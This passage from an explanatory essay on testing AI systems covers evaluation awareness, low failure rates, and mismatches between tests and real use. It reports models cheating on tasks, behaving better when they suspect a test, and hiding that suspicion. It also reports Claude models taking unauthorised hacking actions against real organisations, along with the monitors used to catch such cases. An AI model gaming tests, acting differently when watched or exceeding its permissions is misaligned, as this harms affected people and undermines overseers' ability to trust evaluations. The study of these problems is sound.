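Anthropic also tried to measure whether the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about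 how the choices changed or by how much. The 43% could include transcripts where the model added a polite remark about the test as well as transcripts where it dropped a plan to cheat.

Testers can measure the size of the effect the same way they measure bias, by changing one detail and running the task again. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating, adding a line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%.

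The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative. The task was also one on which Fable 5.2 was already known to cheat. On the full set of these tempting tasks, the model cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, the low rate on the tempting tasks partly reflects how easy those tasks are to recognise.

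Testers can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). A tester who counted only disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen, when it had risen.

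Testers can respond to a model's awareness of being tested by making tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies deploy models. Testers can also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to model internals to deal with cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. They can then weaken the internal signals associated with being in a test and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. This may disturb other things as well, so a fair comparison also needs a run in which they alter an unrelated signal by the same amount.

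Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* lists four claims that a developer should be able to support before continuing to build frontier models. Only one rests mainly on tests. The other three are that training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer, that no such attempt happened during internal use, and that reasoning about such an attempt would be detected.

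A model may also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Repetition was useful here because, if the true rate was nine in 43, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

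*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the incident. The model's reasoning often included invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

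Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were trained better or because they recognized the test. Repeating the same tests could not settle this, because both explanations predict the same good results.

### Failure rates too low to confirm by testing

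Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades before AI testers. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing can't show that software meets the strictest safety requirements, even when it does. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the earlier paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

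Their argument also covers how much confidence a clean record deserves. Suppose that software fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour and that, before testing, every value of λ seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t × exp(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is then

∫ exp(−λs) × t exp(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), integrating over all λ from 0 upwards.

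If s equals t, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only a one-in-two chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. Much greater confidence must rest on other evidence, such as an analysis of the design or experience with similar software. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence is useful, but doubted that it could support claims of such extreme reliability.

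*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

An AI model that answers short questions is easier to test than an aircraft. A thousand copies, each taking one second per question, could complete three billion runs in about five weeks. But the questions would have to be a fair sample of future use, and the grader would have to raise almost no false alarms in billions of responses. If the model were an agent whose tasks took an hour each, the same number of runs would take a thousand copies about 340 years.

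The argument applies only in part to importance sampling and the other rare-event methods described earlier, because they need far fewer runs. But these methods don't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of or kinds of input that nobody included. Much of the remaining risk in a well-tested system probably comes from these.

A more practical reply is to design the whole system so that no single part needs such a low failure rate. Suppose an AI agent attempts a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, and a separate check misses one such action in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in ten million tasks. Confirming the two rates separately would take about 30,000 tasks in which the agent attempts nothing dangerous and 3,000 dangerous actions that the check catches, while confirming the combined rate directly would take about 30 million tasks. The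 calculation depends heavily on independence. If the check is a similar model that fails on the same unusual inputs, the combined rate could be nearly as high as one in 10,000. Testers can look for shared failures by running the check on the agent's actual failures instead of invented ones.

### Differences between the test and real use

A system's average failure rate depends on who uses it and for what. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of questions in English and 4% of questions in Welsh. If 5% of the test questions are in Welsh, the average failure rate in the test is about 0.3%. If a Welsh council then uses the chatbot and 40% of the questions it receives are in Welsh, the rate rises to about 1.7%, although the model hasn't changed. A tester who reported the two languages separately could have predicted this without more runs. If the test had included no Welsh questions, repeating it would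 not have revealed the higher failure rate in Welsh, however many runs there were.

Long conversations give a model more chances to fail. If each response has a 0.1% chance of failure, a conversation of 200 responses has an 18% chance of at least one failure, assuming that the probability stays constant. It may not, because a user can build up to a harmful request over many messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5 to single harmful requests. Over several turns, it did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Testing only single requests would not have shown these differences between subjects.

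Tools and safeguards can also differ between the test and the product, which can make the results look better or worse than what users see. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards that it applies in its products, so users may see fewer failures than the testers did. Because the results describe the model without those safeguards, a buyer who wants to know how the product behaves has to test the product.

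Sometimes testers are wrong about the test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Every repeat with that set-up would have carried the same risk. Partly because of what such incidents revealed, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

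Anthropic found the cases by searching its records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This found the same four cases and no others as serious. The wider search makes it less likely that those records contain other cases as serious, but it relied on a model to judge other models' behaviour, and it could only find cases with the signs the scan checked for.

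Results from one version of a system may also not hold for the next. Developers can rerun a fixed set of inputs after each update to catch changes on those inputs, and monitor real use to look for others. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions in time to block them or call in a person, but warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that relies on a monitor should therefore test it by planting known failures among ordinary records and counting how many it catches, and should repeat the test whenever the model or the monitor changes.
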